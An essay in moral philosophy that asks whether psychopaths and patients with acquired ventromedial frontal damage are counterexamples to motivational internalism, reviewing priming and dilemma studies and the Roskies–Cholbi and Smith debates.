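Sackris complains that philosophers have exaggerated psychopaths' moral deficit. He quotes Jesse Prinz, who wrote in 2007 that psychopaths "seem to comprehend morality, but they really don't", and mentions similar claims by Michael Smith and Victor Kumar. In a 2017 paper, *Philosophers on Psychopaths*, Jalava and Griffiths make the related complaint that philosophers have been drawn to Blair's work without good reason. Blair based his famous conclusion about the moral/conventional task on ten psychopaths, and Sackris points out that only six of them answered differently from healthy people.

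The complaint is a fair one against Prinz. If psychopaths had no moral concepts, we would expect bigger and more consistent differences than researchers have found. It is less fair to Kumar, who claims only an impairment. The research doesn't rule that out, though it gives little reason to think the impairment is large.

Critics also complain that philosophers write about "the psychopath" as if all psychopaths were alike. Sackris quotes a 2015 book by Jalava, Griffiths and Maraun, which suggests that brain scans of psychopaths may give such inconsistent results because people with the diagnosis have nothing in common except their "moral transgressions". Larsen likewise thinks that clinical samples are more mixed than researchers usually assume, and that the standard tools misclassify many people as psychopaths. Psychopaths also differ in how they respond to dilemmas. Marshall and colleagues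 describe research by Koenigs and others in which psychopathic prisoners who felt little anxiety were more willing to inflict personal harm than those who were more anxious.

These complaints are a problem for internalists who rely on psychology to show that psychopaths make no moral judgments. These internalists can still say that psychopaths give normal answers by copying other people. But then normal answers are no longer evidence either way, and internalists need another way to tell whether the opinions a psychopath gives are his own.

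The second complaint also applies to externalists. They typically take evidence that psychopaths make moral judgments from one set of studies, and evidence that psychopaths don't care from clinical descriptions of other people. This is reasonable only if psychopaths are all alike. Suppose that in a prison with 20 psychopaths, 12 make moral judgments and eight have no moral motivation. Both premises of the externalist's argument would then be true of many psychopaths, but there might be no amoralists among them, because the two groups might not overlap.

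A mixed group leaves externalists some hope, because they need only one amoralist and a group average could easily hide one. To find one, they would have to study both the judgments and the motives of the same person. A thorough study of one prisoner would be more useful for this than a study of another few hundred students with slightly raised questionnaire scores.

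## Can an experiment tell a person's own moral judgment from a report of other people's?

An internalist who says that psychopaths use moral words in inverted commas is making a claim about their minds, and researchers can test at least part of it. If a psychopath merely reports other people's standards, he should know roughly what other people condemn, but his own standards or reactions should be missing or different. Psychologists have looked for two signs of this. A psychopath might admit to laxer standards when asked what he himself finds acceptable, or he might lack the quick, unintended reaction that most people have to a word like "murder".

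### Your standards and society's

In *Psychopathy and Moral Dilemma Judgments*, Luke and Gawronski (2021) gave 337 American online workers CNI dilemmas, like the one about the doctor and the dangerous drug. They asked some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would find it acceptable.

Suppose that people with psychopathic traits are readier than others to say that a doctor may drug a patient without his consent. They might not know that society condemns this, or they might know and disagree. It is also possible that some people have no standards of their own and simply repeat society's when asked for their opinion. Each of these explanations predicts a different pattern of answers:

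| People with psychopathic traits | Unusual answers about their own standards? | Unusual answers about society's? |
|---|---|---|
| misjudge what society condemns, and go by that | Yes | Yes |
| know what society condemns, but have other standards | Yes | No |
| know what society condemns, and repeat it as their own opinion | No | No |

*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) summarises the results, which differed for each part of the model. People with more psychopathic traits had a weaker preference for inaction in their own standards, but they seemed to know as well as other people what society expects. Their weaker sensitivity to consequences mostly reflected an unusual view of what society accepts. Both their own standards and their view of society's seemed to affect their sensitivity to moral norms, which is the part most closely related to thinking an act wrong.

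None of these results fit the last row of the table, so they don't support the simplest version of the inverted-commas reply, which says that psychopaths accurately repeat what everyone else thinks. An internalist could turn to Finlay's version, in which psychopaths defer to other people but partly misunderstand them. If they went by a mistaken idea of what society accepts, their answers about both their own standards and society's would be unusual. But this wouldn't explain the weaker preference for inaction, where their own standards differed although they seemed to know what society expects.

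The link between psychopathic traits and sensitivity to norms is also fairly strong. Gawronski and Ng combined the available CNI studies and found a correlation of −0.45, compared with −0.15 for sensitivity to consequences and −0.16 for the preference for inaction. Researchers have found the link with norms both when they asked participants what is acceptable and when they asked what participants would do. So psychopathic traits probably affect more than people's choices, although the answers of the French students studied by Tassy and colleagues had suggested that they affect only choices.

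This mostly helps internalists. A man who knows that society condemns an act but finds it acceptable himself is not an amoralist, because he doesn't judge the act to be wrong. He is closer to the psychopath Levy predicted, who denies that some moral rules bind him. An externalist needs someone who says he personally finds the act unacceptable but still doesn't care.

But "acceptable" is as ambiguous as "binding". Someone who says that drugging the patient is acceptable to him may mean only that he wouldn't mind, even if he thinks it is wrong. A safer question would have been whether participants themselves thought the act was wrong, even if it didn't bother them.

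People can also give unusual answers about society without being ignorant of its standards. People often assume that others think as they do, so a man with lax standards may guess that society is lax too. Carelessness could produce the same pattern. In the CNI model, someone who answers at random seems insensitive to both consequences and norms, whichever question he is answering. If he also fills in the psychopathy questionnaire at random, he will score near the middle of the scale, higher than most people do. A few participants like this could make people with psychopathic traits seem to misunderstand society when they don't. The participants were also members of the public, so we can't be sure that prisoners with a diagnosis of psychopathy would answer the same way.

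### Knowing the words

Asking people for their own opinions works only if they answer honestly, and psychopaths can't be relied on to do that. Some researchers have therefore measured reactions too quick to plan.

One such study is *They know the words, but not the music* (2006), by K. S. Blair, Richell and colleagues, including James Blair, who had given psychopaths the moral/conventional task. They tested men in English prisons, comparing psychopaths, who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, with prisoners who scored 20 or less. Each man saw one word briefly, then another, and had to say as fast as he could whether the second was positive or negative. People usually answer faster when both words are positive or both are negative, an effect psychologists call affective priming. For example, they classify an unpleasant word faster after "bomb" than after "song".

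The 20 comparison prisoners were on average about 53 milliseconds faster after a matching word than after a clashing one, while the 24 psychopaths were only about 17 milliseconds faster. In another task, with 18 men in each group, the prisoners had to say whether a word named an animal. Both groups were about 25 milliseconds faster when the first word was also an animal than when it was a fruit. Neither group showed a clear effect when they had to recognise fruit, but the result for animals suggests that the psychopaths did not have a general problem with word meanings.

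The psychopaths therefore seem a little like Smith's blind speaker, who uses colour words correctly without having the experience that goes with them. But they could still make the judgments the task required. They classified words as positive or negative about as accurately as the other prisoners did, and they later rated the unpleasant words just as unpleasant as the other prisoners did. If weak priming doesn't stop a man from judging that a bomb is bad, we can't assume it would stop him from judging that murder is wrong.

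Blair and colleagues also chose words for their emotional force, not their moral meaning, and the psychopaths showed no significant priming for pleasant or unpleasant words. Priming correlated negatively with antisocial behaviour (−0.48) about as strongly as with emotional detachment (−0.46). So the study shows that psychopaths react weakly to emotional words in general, and we can't trace this to their lack of guilt or empathy in particular.

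### "Murder", then "baking"

In *Implicit moral evaluations* (2017), Cameron, Payne and colleagues developed a priming test about right and wrong, the Moral Categorization Task. A participant sees a yellow word, the prime, for a tenth of a second and then, after a short gap, a blue word, the target. She must ignore the prime and press one key if the target names something morally wrong and another if it doesn't. If the prime is "murder" and the target is "baking", people sometimes press the key for "wrong" by mistake. The researchers set a deadline for responding, often half a second, so that people make enough mistakes to study.

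Someone might condemn baking because she reacted to "murder", or because she was rushed and guessed. To separate these causes, the researchers use a model with three probabilities. I is the probability that she judges the target as she intends to (unrelated to the I for inaction in the CNI model). U is the probability that, if she doesn't, her unintended reaction to the prime determines her answer. B is the probability that she presses "wrong" if neither determines it. When "baking" follows "murder", the probability that she condemns baking is (1 − I)(U + (1 − U)B).

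The researchers assume that a neutral prime, such as "golf", has no effect, so the probability of a mistake about "baking" after it is (1 − I)B. After "murder", the probability is higher by (1 − I)(1 − B)U. If the values of I and B stay the same, people who react more strongly to "murder" will make more of these extra mistakes.

In the first experiment, students with a deadline of 400 milliseconds had an I of 0.32, a U of 0.35 and a B of 0.51. With these values, the model predicts that they will condemn a neutral act 46% of the time after a moral wrong and 35% of the time after another neutral act, and the actual figures were 47% and 34%. Students who had 800 milliseconds were much better at judging the target as they intended, with an I of 0.76, but their U was 0.38, about the same as the other group's. We would expect this if U measures a reaction that people can't easily control, even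 when they have more time.

"Murder" might have this effect only because it is an unpleasant word. To test this, Cameron and colleagues tried primes such as "cancer" and "bankruptcy", which people rate as about equally unpleasant but which don't name moral wrongs. These also led people to condemn neutral acts, but less often, with a U of 0.12 compared with 0.21 for moral wrongs. But participants had trouble distinguishing "bad" from "wrong". They called targets such as "cancer" morally wrong more than half the time, and the model did not fit until the researchers left those trials out.

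The test might also measure only what people know about society's opinions. To check this, the researchers asked 58 students to type in two acts they personally believed were wrong, and used one of them as a prime. It had almost the same effect as the standard list, with a U of 0.28 compared with 0.27. But the acts the students named most often were murder, rape, cheating and lying. Someone with no moral opinions who knew what society condemns could have typed the same words. To tell a personal reaction from knowledge of convention, we need an act that people disagree about.

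In 2012, North Carolina voted on a constitutional amendment that defined marriage as between one man and one woman. The researchers tested 63 voters outside polling stations in one county. After seeing "gay marriage", those who had voted for the amendment wrongly condemned neutral acts 8% of the time, compared with 3% after a neutral word. Those who had voted against it did so 5% of the time in both cases. Both groups presumably knew what people in the county thought about gay marriage, so the difference between them suggests that the test can detect a person's own attitude.

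The researchers acknowledge that this is only weak evidence. Many voters ignored the deadline and so made few mistakes, and the difference in U between the two groups was not quite significant. An internalist could add that those who voted for the amendment might have been reacting to what their church or party condemns, and so still to a group's opinion, though a smaller group than society.

### Sinnott-Armstrong's prisoners

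Cameron and colleagues could compare the results of 235 students with their personalities. Students with more psychopathic traits reacted less to moral wrongs. The correlation was −0.20, so psychopathic traits explained about 4% of the variation in these reactions. Psychopathic traits had no reliable link with reactions to words like "cancer".

Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of that paper, describes a more striking result from a priming task of this kind that he and his collaborators gave to prisoners. Moral wrongs produced the usual reaction in prisoners low in psychopathy, but a "markedly reduced or absent" one in those high in it. The psychopathic prisoners still reacted normally to words that were unpleasant but not moral, so it is unlikely that they were just better at ignoring the prime. But he doesn't say how many prisoners took part or how large the difference was, and he doesn't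 name a published study that does. "Reduced" and "absent" also mean very different things for internalism, which requires only a little motivation.

He concludes that psychopaths do not make moral judgments in the same sense as other people. They can state moral rules, but their moral talk is "in effect, in inverted commas", and they use it to manipulate others or appear to conform. He thinks psychopaths can't easily fake the test, because the reactions take less than a second and people can't consciously control them.

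Sinnott-Armstrong can hold this view and still accept the findings of the 2012 study of offenders and the 2013 review, both of which he helped to write. Neither found much sign that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong. In many places, a defendant counts as legally insane if a mental disorder prevents her from appreciating that her act was wrong, and the law distinguishes appreciating this from merely knowing it. Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that appreciation requires the automatic reaction as well as the knowledge. On his view, the offenders who sorted the list correctly may have known which acts were wrong without appreciating that they were.

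### A missing feeling or a missing judgment?

An externalist can accept all of these results and say that psychopaths make moral judgments but lack a feeling that usually goes with them. Sinnott-Armstrong's own comparison with racial bias supports this reply. He notes that many people endorse racial equality although tests like these reveal their automatic biases. We usually think that such people sincerely believe in equality and have reactions that don't match their belief, not that they are only reporting what others think. If a person can believe in equality without the matching automatic reaction, he might also be able to judge that murder is wrong without one.

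Automatic reactions can also outlast the judgments they came from. A woman whose parents taught her that dancing is sinful may still flinch at the word years after deciding they were wrong. If she can have the reaction without the judgment, it isn't obvious why someone else couldn't make the judgment without having the reaction.

North Carolina voters who voted against the amendment made no more mistakes after words like "murder" than after neutral words, probably because they took their time. Nobody would infer that they had no moral opinions about murder. Sinnott-Armstrong can reply that his test did work on the prisoners who were low in psychopathy, so the psychopaths' weaker reaction needs some other explanation. He is right, but the explanation could still be that psychopaths feel less.

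His finding that psychopaths reacted normally to other unpleasant words may even favour this explanation. Most people find "murder" and "cancer" about equally unpleasant, and "cancer" alone was enough to cause the students to make some mistakes. So if a prisoner disliked murder as much as other people do and lacked only the judgment that it is wrong, "murder" should still affect him about as much as "cancer" does. If the word has no effect on him, he doesn't seem to find murder unpleasant. Perhaps he dreads cancer because he could get it, and doesn't much mind what happens to other people. He might lack the moral judgment as well, but the test gives no separate reason to think so. This argument depends on how weak the prisoners' reactions were, which we can't tell without the figures.

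The model doesn't settle the matter for externalists either. In its terms, a psychopath with a high I and a low U has good intentional judgment and a weak unintended reaction. He sounds like an amoralist, especially if the unintended reaction is what normally moves people. But a high I shows only that he presses the right key when he sees "theft" or "painting", which he could do by remembering which acts other people call wrong. So the intentional part of the test has the same weakness as asking him, and the unintentional part may measure feeling instead of judgment.

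### Do psychopaths' mistakes reveal their own opinions?

Kumar has an argument against the inverted-commas reply that doesn't depend on automatic reactions. In the 2012 study, offenders with more of the affective traits did worse, which Kumar thinks is evidence that they weren't merely reporting other people's views. A man needs intelligence and some experience of other people to know what they condemn, but it isn't clear why he would need to feel guilt. If his lack of feeling affects his answers, they seem to come at least partly from his own moral judgment.

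Kumar's argument would be convincing if people who don't share others' feelings could learn what others condemn as well as people who do. But Luke and Gawronski's results give some reason to doubt this, since people with more psychopathic traits also gave unusual answers about society's standards. A man who has never felt guilty may find it hard to guess what will outrage his neighbours, and his mistakes would then fit Finlay's version of the reply. Kumar's argument works better against an internalist who says that psychopaths have learned other people's standards perfectly.

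Researchers could learn more from opinions that a psychopath does not share with the people around him. They could ask a prisoner about a range of acts, and ask separately what he thinks the public, his family and the other prisoners would say about each. They should include the other prisoners because a man who says that it is wrong to inform on a friend may be reporting the prison's code. If he calls an act wrong that he believes all these groups accept, the researchers could ask for his reasons and see whether he applies them to new cases. They could also tell him about a survey in which even fewer people agreed with him than he had expected. If he kept his opinion, but showed no preference for avoiding the act when he could do so without giving anything up, internalists would find it very hard to say whose opinion he was reporting, if not his own.

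## Are people with adult brain damage a clearer counterexample?

Internalists can suggest that a psychopath never learned what it is for an act to be wrong. This is much harder to believe about someone who had ordinary moral feelings for decades and lost them after a brain injury. If moral concepts are like colour concepts, as Smith suggests, such a person resembles someone who goes blind at forty and still knows what red is.

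Some people lose social emotion and good conduct after damage in adulthood to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Neurologists call this acquired sociopathy. The philosopher Adina Roskies brought patients with this damage, or VM patients, into the debate about internalism. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), she argued that they have normal moral beliefs but no inclination to act on them, which would make them "walking counterexamples".

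### EVR

The best-known VM patient is EVR, who kept the accounts of a home-building firm. He was happily married with two children before surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain when he was 35. His intelligence stayed normal, but he lost his tact and judgment, went bankrupt, and was soon without his wife and friends. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* (de Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues, 2019) recounts that Eslinger and Damasio coined the term "acquired sociopathy" to describe him. They contrasted him with psychopaths, who never learn to behave acceptably, because EVR had learned to and had done so for most of his life.

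In 1991 Saver and Damasio tested whether he still had his social knowledge. Blair and Cipolotti (2000), in *Impaired social response reversal*, name two of the tests he passed. One asked him to predict what would happen next in cartoons of social scenes. The other was Kohlberg's moral judgment interview, which uses dilemmas like that of a man whose dying wife needs a drug.

Roskies and Kumar both cite this study as evidence that VM patients can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. But neither of these tests is the moral/conventional task. Kohlberg's interview measures how people justify a decision, and doesn't include questions about whether hitting a child would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it. EVR's result is good evidence that he could reason about moral questions, but it doesn't show whether he would have passed the task that Blair's psychopaths failed.

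Damasio and his colleagues also measured skin conductance in VM patients while showing them pictures of social disasters, mutilation and nudity. Most people react to such pictures, but the patients showed no response when they only looked at them and a normal response when the experimenters asked them to describe what they saw. So the patients had not entirely lost the bodily reaction, which matters if we want to use its absence as evidence that nothing moves them.

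### Roskies's argument

Roskies's argument can be set out in three premises:

If internalism is true, anyone who believes it is right to do something in certain circumstances is motivated to do it in those circumstances.

(2) VM patients believe that it is right to do certain things.

(3) They are not motivated to do them.

If all three are true, internalism is false. The evidence for (2) is that VM patients answer moral questions much as other people do, reason well about them and do not seem to be lying. Nothing we know about VM damage suggests it erases what people knew before. The evidence for (3) is the patients' conduct and their missing skin responses.

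An internalist could try to avoid the counterexample by weakening the claim in (1). Roskies's *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* argues that internalism is either a substantive claim, which the patients show to be false, or too weak to be philosophically interesting. This is fair to someone who retreats to saying that moral beliefs usually motivate, since externalists agree. It is less obviously fair to someone who says that moral beliefs necessarily motivate rational people, because Brink, whose amoralist is perfectly rational, denies this too.

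In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies (2006) proposes that we need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. On her model, adult damage leaves a patient's moral beliefs intact but cuts the pathway by which thinking about right and wrong normally activates emotion and motivation. Damage in infancy prevents a child from learning moral concepts at all. If moral beliefs motivate us only because of how our brains are wired, then moral belief and motivation aren't necessarily connected, since the wiring can fail.

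She compares VM patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who have trouble forming new memories but keep their old ones. When such a patient describes his life before the injury, we don't doubt that he believes what he says.

The comparison makes Roskies's model plausible, but it doesn't settle whether what survives VM damage is a moral belief. A man with hippocampal damage who remembers his childhood home may be able to walk there, which gives us evidence of the memory besides what he says. We have little evidence of a VM patient's moral beliefs beyond what he says. An internalist can therefore accept everything Roskies says about the brain's connections and still deny that a patient is making a moral judgment once the pathway is cut.

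### Judging in the laboratory and judging at home

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied to Roskies in 2008. They argue that internalism is about first-person judgments made in the situation, when someone thinks "I ought to do this now". The questions in Kohlberg's interview are about a fictional man, so EVR may make few or no moral judgments about his own life even though he answered well.

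Suppose a VM patient has promised to fetch his daughter from school at four, but at half past four he is still at his desk, sorting papers. He may not have thought of the promise, in which case he made no judgment that could have motivated him. Or he may have thought "I ought to be at the school" and felt no inclination to get up. Only the second possibility is a problem for internalism, and EVR's disastrous life after surgery is consistent with either.

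Roskies could say that the patient, who believes that people should keep their promises and knows that he has made one, needs only a very simple inference to conclude that he should keep it. If he can reason about a stranger's dilemma, he can surely reason this far about himself. But VM patients may be able to draw such a conclusion and still be bad at drawing it at the right moment. In her answer to Kennett and Fine, Roskies stood by her argument but conceded that it rested on the best data so far and that more evidence was needed.

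We could try to settle it by telephoning the man and asking whether he ought to be at the school. If he says "Yes, I ought to go" and returns to his papers, he has at least stated a judgment of the right kind. But the question might change his motivation. VM patients had normal skin responses once the experimenters asked them to describe what they saw, so drawing his attention to his daughter might make him want to fetch her, even if only slightly. He would then have acquired the judgment and the motive together, as internalists expect.

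This is speculative, because a reaction to a picture of a mutilated body differs from an inclination to keep a promise. But it makes it risky to infer that a patient whose response is flat when he is merely looking would still be unmoved after making a judgment. Something similar seems to be true of psychopaths. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, mention research in which psychopathic offenders did not empathize spontaneously but did when researchers encouraged them to.

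### Do VM patients believe what they say?

Michael Cholbi's 2006 reply is more unusual because he grants Roskies so much. He accepts that VM patients understand moral concepts, reason well about morality, aren't trying to deceive anyone and aren't using moral words in inverted commas. He still doubts that they have the moral beliefs they express.

One of his reasons is that you can reason from a claim without believing it. An atheist can work out what God would want if God existed. Similarly, a VM patient might see that if it is wrong to enslave people, it is wrong to sell them, without believing that either is wrong. Roskies answers that this can't explain how patients respond to a direct question. Someone who accepts only the conditional has no answer to "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" If VM patients answer yes, they must be relying on some moral claim that isn't hypothetical.

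Cholbi might say that these patients merely suppose it. He would then need to explain why a brain injury should turn a person's moral beliefs into suppositions with the same content, and why the patient reasons from these suppositions rather than from his real beliefs. Roskies is right that this looks much less likely than the simple explanation that the patient still believes what he did before the injury.

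Cholbi's next argument is better. We judge what people believe partly by how they behave, and someone who believes something characteristically acts and feels in certain ways. VM patients talk as if they had moral beliefs but don't act or feel as if they did, so we have reason to doubt that they hold the beliefs they express.

Roskies replies that Cholbi's argument depends on what "characteristically" means. If it means that everyone with a moral belief must be motivated by it, Cholbi is assuming internalism. If it means that most people are, VM patients may be among the exceptions, and Roskies's model explains why.

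But Cholbi can treat behaviour as evidence of belief rather than a requirement for it. If a man tells us that the ice on a pond is safe and then walks round it, we doubt that he believes it, without assuming that beliefs about ice necessarily motivate. We might change our minds if we learned that he was afraid of open spaces. Roskies thinks VM damage, like the fear, explains the behaviour without removing the belief. This seems reasonable for patients who had the belief before their injury, and it is one way in which they are better counterexamples than psychopaths.

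Cholbi also argues that VM patients are unreliable about their own moral beliefs because they are bad at working out other people's. He thinks a person can justifiably attribute a belief to herself only if she can justifiably attribute it to others. Roskies points out that Fermat could attribute belief in his last theorem to himself but could not have justifiably attributed it to anyone else. If Cholbi's principle were true, people could not recognise new ideas as their own.

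VM patients' difficulties are mostly with emotion. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) found that 20 VM patients were worse than healthy people at interpreting nonverbal expressions of feeling. Roskies notes that such patients pass the ordinary tests of whether someone understands that another person has a false belief. They have trouble recognising a faux pas, which requires working out what someone will feel as well as what she thinks. Trouble predicting other people's feelings is a poor reason to think that these patients are mistaken about their own moral opinions, such as their opinion of slavery.

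### Moved, but not to act

Kennett and Fine also suggest that VM patients may be morally motivated after all. Internalism allows other motives to outweigh a moral one, and in a VM patient a motive might also fail to have its usual effect on his actions.

Damasio and his colleagues used a card game that gives some support to this. Players choose from four packs, two of which give large rewards but even larger losses. Healthy people learn to avoid these two packs, and their skin reacts before they take a card from one. VM patients keep choosing them and show no such reaction, but nobody concludes that they don't want to win. If they can want to win and still choose badly, EVR could have wanted to treat people decently and still have treated them badly, especially since his business decisions hurt him as well as others.

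Roskies would reply that VM damage should affect motivation itself, because the ventromedial cortex feeds into the brain's emotional and motivational systems. That is a good reason to expect weaker moral motives, but not to expect none, unless the damage cuts every route from moral judgment to motivation. We can't tell from the location of an injury whether it does. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues cite patients with extensive damage to both frontal lobes who never became sociopathic.

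Their review found only 85 cases of acquired sociopathy in the literature, including some that began at birth or in childhood. They selected cases that showed a lasting disregard for other people's rights, which overlaps with the antisocial factor of the PCL-R but not necessarily with the factor that includes lack of guilt and empathy. So someone with a clear case of acquired sociopathy may still feel guilt.

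Experiments with money give mixed results. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes a study in which VM patients were more likely than other people to reject unfair offers. Someone who didn't care about fairness would have taken the money, but these patients were the ones being treated unfairly, and people can resent being cheated without minding that they cheat others.

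Scheffer and colleagues describe another experiment, in which participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy before playing the game. Other participants gave more money to partners they believed were suffering, but VM patients did not. This result fits Roskies's description of the patients better. But it would count against internalism only if the patients thought they ought to give more, and we can't tell from the result whether they did.

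Scheffer and colleagues expected to find that VM patients avoid empathy. Participants chose 40 times between two decks of cards. Choosing the first deck meant concentrating on the feelings of a child refugee in a photograph, and choosing the second meant describing the child's appearance. The 13 VM patients chose the first deck 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 37% for healthy people. In a second version, about another person's reaction to a picture, the patients again showed no sign of avoiding empathy more than others did.

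The researchers conclude that VM patients may still be motivated to empathise, at least in a laboratory. Their result doesn't support Roskies, but it doesn't show much motivation either, because a person who didn't care which deck he got would choose the first about half the time. Someone may also be curious about a stranger's feelings without being inclined to help him.

### When the judgments change too

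VM patients are good counterexamples only if their moral judgments survive the injury, and there is some evidence that these change too. Blair and Cipolotti tested J.S., a 56-year-old electrical engineer who had injured the front of his brain. A relative said he had been quiet and never aggressive before the injury. Afterwards he attacked hospital staff without regret, and once kept pushing a woman around in her wheelchair while she screamed.

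J.S. took the moral/conventional task with nine moral and nine conventional stories. The table compares his answers with the average answers of ten prisoners. The last two rows combine two questions about what would be permissible if there were no rule.

| | J.S. | Five psychopaths | Five other prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of moral wrongs (out of 90) | 90 | 87.2 | 78.4 |
| Seriousness of conventional breaches (out of 90) | 84 | 79.6 | 29.8 |
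| "Not allowed" without a rule: moral (out of 18) | 18 | 17.6 | 18 |
| "Not allowed" without a rule: conventional (out of 18) | 18 | 16.8 | 7.4 |

J.S. was as strict as the psychopaths. Blair had suggested that psychopaths were strict because they hoped to get out of prison sooner. But J.S. was in hospital, and he openly blamed the nurses for his attacks, saying they were too slow, so he doesn't seem to have been trying to make a good impression. His answers suggest that a person can be strict about every rule for some other reason, perhaps because he can't tell which rules matter.

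He wasn't strict about everything, though. In a set of stories about adult life, some involving violence or public nudity, he recognised only 8 of 20 violations of social norms, while healthy people recognised 16 to 19. It would be hard to describe his moral judgment as intact.

J.S. is only one patient, and his scan suggested damage to the left amygdala as well, so we can't assume that other VM patients are like him. But his case and EVR's together raise a problem for Roskies. J.S.'s skin response to angry and sad faces was very weak even when he had to name or rate what he saw, although he reacted normally to a loud clap and to his own name. So he is a better example than Damasio's patients of someone without social emotions, but a worse example of someone who still judges as he used to.

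VM patients also give unusual answers to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Koenigs and colleagues found in 2007 that they were more willing than other people to approve of pushing a man in front of a trolley, and *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites two further studies with similar results. In healthy people, a stronger skin response to such dilemmas goes with less willingness to approve of the harm. VM patients showed no such response before approving of it.

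Even Roskies's comparison with the hippocampus is now less straightforward. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with hippocampal damage were less likely than other people to approve of sacrificing one person, and became more emotional during the task. So damage that spares people's old memories can still affect their moral judgments.

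Roskies relied partly on the claim that VM patients answer moral questions the same way as everyone else, which now looks too strong. She could still say that the patients have kept their general moral beliefs, such as that killing is wrong, and differ from other people only when applying those beliefs to strange new cases. Approving of the push also isn't a sign that someone has no moral opinions, because utilitarians approve of it too.

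The unusual answers also make it harder to say that VM patients only repeat what others think. Most people refuse to push the man, so a patient repeating the usual opinion should refuse too. An internalist might say that the patient has misjudged what others would think, and J.S.'s inability to say when people would be angry makes this a serious possibility. But an adult who learned morality normally before his injury has an obvious source for his own opinions, one that a psychopath may never have had.

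A patient who thinks it right to push the man, and feels no reluctance to do it, is not a counterexample to internalism, because his judgment and his motivation have changed together. Roskies needs a patient who still thinks he ought not to desert his family or cheat his partners, but has lost all motivation to avoid doing so. EVR may have been such a patient, but a moral judgment interview and his skin's response to pictures are not enough to show it.

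## Could psychopaths make moral judgments and internalism still be true?

A psychopath who sincerely judged that stealing is wrong but had no motive at all not to steal would refute unconditional internalism, the original version of the view and the one usually stated in this debate. Many internalists would be untroubled, because they defend weaker versions. Eggers notes that these now dominate the debate. The table compares them with unconditional internalism.

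| Version | Claim | What follows about the unmoved psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Everyone who makes a moral judgment has some motivation to act on it. | He can't exist. |
| Rationality | Every rational person who makes a moral judgment has some motivation to act on it. | He can exist, but he must be irrational. |
| Normality | Every psychologically normal person who makes a moral judgment has some motivation to act on it. | He can exist, but he must be abnormal. |
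| Community | A community can't make moral judgments unless its members are generally moved by them. | He can exist if he belongs to a community of people who are moved. |

### Smith's practicality requirement

The best-known weaker version is Smith's. His "practicality requirement" is that someone who judges an act right either has some motivation to do it or is practically irrational. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, explains that Smith added the second possibility to allow for weakness of will, depression, apathy, addiction and compulsion. Strandberg also sets out how Smith derives the requirement. Applied to a loan, the argument runs:

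1. If it is right for you to repay the loan, you have a reason to repay it.
2. What you have a reason to do is what you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational.
3. So if you judge that it is right to repay, you believe that you would want to repay if you were fully rational.
4. If you believe this and have no desire to repay, your attitudes don't fit together, and that is a form of irrationality.

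A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has every relevant true one, and deliberates so well that her desires form a coherent whole. The practicality requirement sets a much lower standard of rationality. Smith imagines two people who both believe they would want to do something if their desires were fully informed and coherent, but only one of them wants to do it. That person has the more coherent mind, even if the belief they share is false.

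Smith's account works well for a psychopath who thinks he would want to be honest if he thought clearly but doesn't care, like a woman who believes she would want to see a dentist if she were thinking straight but has no desire to go. But a psychopath could easily say that stealing is wrong and that he could think about it for a hundred years without caring. His desires would then fit his beliefs about what he would want, so he wouldn't be incoherent. Smith would have to say that this man hasn't judged that stealing is wrong, because on Smith's analysis, to make that judgment is to believe something about what he would want if he were fully rational.

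So Smith concedes less than he seems to. As Bromwich points out, Smith weakened internalism to make room for depressed people, but he still denies that amoralists succeed in making moral judgments. An externalist will say that the psychopath has rejected step 1, because he thinks stealing is wrong but doesn't see that as a reason to avoid it.

Smith's more recent work gives this externalist some support. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he still defends moral rationalism, but bases it on what it is to be an agent instead of on an analysis of everyday moral concepts. He allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined. If it is, a psychopath might have an ordinary moral concept that involves no belief about what rational people want, and the derivation would not apply to the psychopath's judgments.

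### When a good person changes her mind

Smith's main argument against externalism starts from changes of opinion like Jones's about abortion. In his version, one person persuades another to vote for a party she has always opposed, changing her most basic values. If she is good and strong-willed, she will now be motivated to vote for it. Smith can explain this new motivation by saying that a rational person comes to want what she believes she has reason to do. The externalist's obvious explanation is that she has a standing desire to do whatever is right.

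Smith thinks that this gives a good person the wrong motive. She should help you because you need help. If her basic desire is to do the right thing, and she helps you only because helping is right, then in Smith's view she has made a fetish of morality.

Faraci and McPherson (2016), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, reply for the externalist that good people have many motives that usually agree with their moral opinions, such as kindness, respect for others, love for particular people and a desire to be able to justify what they do. This also explains why moral motivation is so uneven. Faraci and McPherson say that vegan philosophers often meet people who are convinced they ought to be vegan but feel no motivation. We tend to believe these people, and we can understand why someone drinking a glass of milk might feel little for distant animals.

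A collection of motives explains Smith's voter less well, because she was just as kind before she changed her mind. If she used to think that welfare matters most and now thinks that liberty does, something has to redirect her. A desire to do what is right would do that, and it isn't as unattractive as Smith suggests. While she was undecided, she could hardly have been moved by the right values for their own sake, because she didn't yet know which they were. James Dreier suggests that externalists could also say that a good person wants to *want* whatever is right. Someone may try to like her sister's new husband for her sister's sake, and end up liking him for himself. In the same way, the voter could come to care about liberty for its own sake.

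The argument is still disputed. Copp (1997) concludes in *Belief, reason, and motivation* that Smith's defence of the practicality requirement fails, and Bosco (2025) questions whether the charge of fetishism is as decisive as Smith thinks. Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns good and strong-willed people, and psychopaths are not good people. An externalist who explains the voter's new motive by her good character expects that a man without that character could change his opinion without gaining a new motive. Smith agrees that this could happen, but only if the man is irrational.

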